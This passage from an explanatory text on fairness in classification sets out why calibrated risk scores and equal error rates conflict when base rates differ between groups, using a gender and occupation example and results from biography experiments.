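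### When group base rates really differ

If 20% of the women and 60% of the men at deployment really are surgeons, the uncorrected probabilities are right, and removing the group prior makes the scores miscalibrated within each group. Of 100 women whose biographies contain the description in the example, about 43 are surgeons, but the corrected model gives each a probability of 75%. About 82 of 100 men with the same description are surgeons, so 75% is too low for them.

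Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, show that this conflict is general. Take a group of N people, of whom μ are surgeons. If the scores are calibrated within the group, they add up to μ. Write a for the average score of the surgeons and b for that of the nurses. Then

μ · a + (N − μ) · b = μ, which gives b / (1 − a) = μ / (N − μ).

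The right-hand side is the odds of being a surgeon in that group. If a and b are the same for women and men, the odds must be too, unless the scores are perfect (a = 1 and b = 0). So when the base rates differ, calibrated but imperfect scores must have different averages for female and male surgeons, for female and male nurses, or both.

The conflict also affects decisions. Suppose the description appears in 75% of surgeons' biographies and 25% of nurses', and the model uses a 50% threshold.

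| | Women, calibrated | Women, group prior removed | Men, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeons correctly labelled | 0% | 75% | 75% |
| Nurses labelled "surgeon" | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| Overall accuracy | 80% | 75% | 75% |
| "Surgeon" labels that are right | – | 43% | 82% |

With calibrated scores, the model never labels a woman a surgeon. Removing the group prior equalises the error rates, but "surgeon" labels are then right much less often for women than for men. Chouldechova described this version of the problem in 2017. For a group with base rate π,

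false-positive rate = [π / (1 − π)] · [(1 − precision) / precision] · recall.

If two groups have different base rates, an imperfect classifier that finds some true cases cannot have the same precision, recall and false-positive rate in both.

One reply is that calibration is a weak guarantee of fair treatment. A model that gave every woman a probability of 20% and every man 60% would be perfectly calibrated within each group if those were the groups' actual rates, even though it ignored everything in their biographies. Another reply is that calibration depends on the population. A probability of 75% is correct for a population in which surgeons and nurses are equally common in both groups. That population may be the right reference for judging what a text says about someone's work, but it is the wrong one for predicting how many surgeons a hospital employs.

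The learned base rates may also be wrong for the people the model will classify. In the training split of the biographies that Matton and colleagues used, 10.7% of the women and 1.3% of the men in the two occupations were paralegals. These shares may not match those in the professions themselves. If the groups have equal base rates at deployment, the conflict disappears, and removing the learned difference should improve calibration.

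In the biography experiments, averaging over both genders reduced the calibration error from 0.268 to 0.152 when gender and occupation were unrelated at test time, but increased it from 0.030 to 0.151 when the training association still held. For models fine-tuned on full texts, the method that chose between fixed and estimated weights did better. It reduced the error from 0.292 to 0.054 in the first case and increased it from 0.038 to 0.055 in the second.

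A team that must report probabilities and also wants equal error rates can keep the calibrated scores and apply a different threshold to each group. In the surgeon example, thresholds of 20% for women and 60% for men give the same decisions as removing each group's prior. The team must still choose between equal error rates and equal precision, and the separate thresholds make the different treatment of the two groups explicit.
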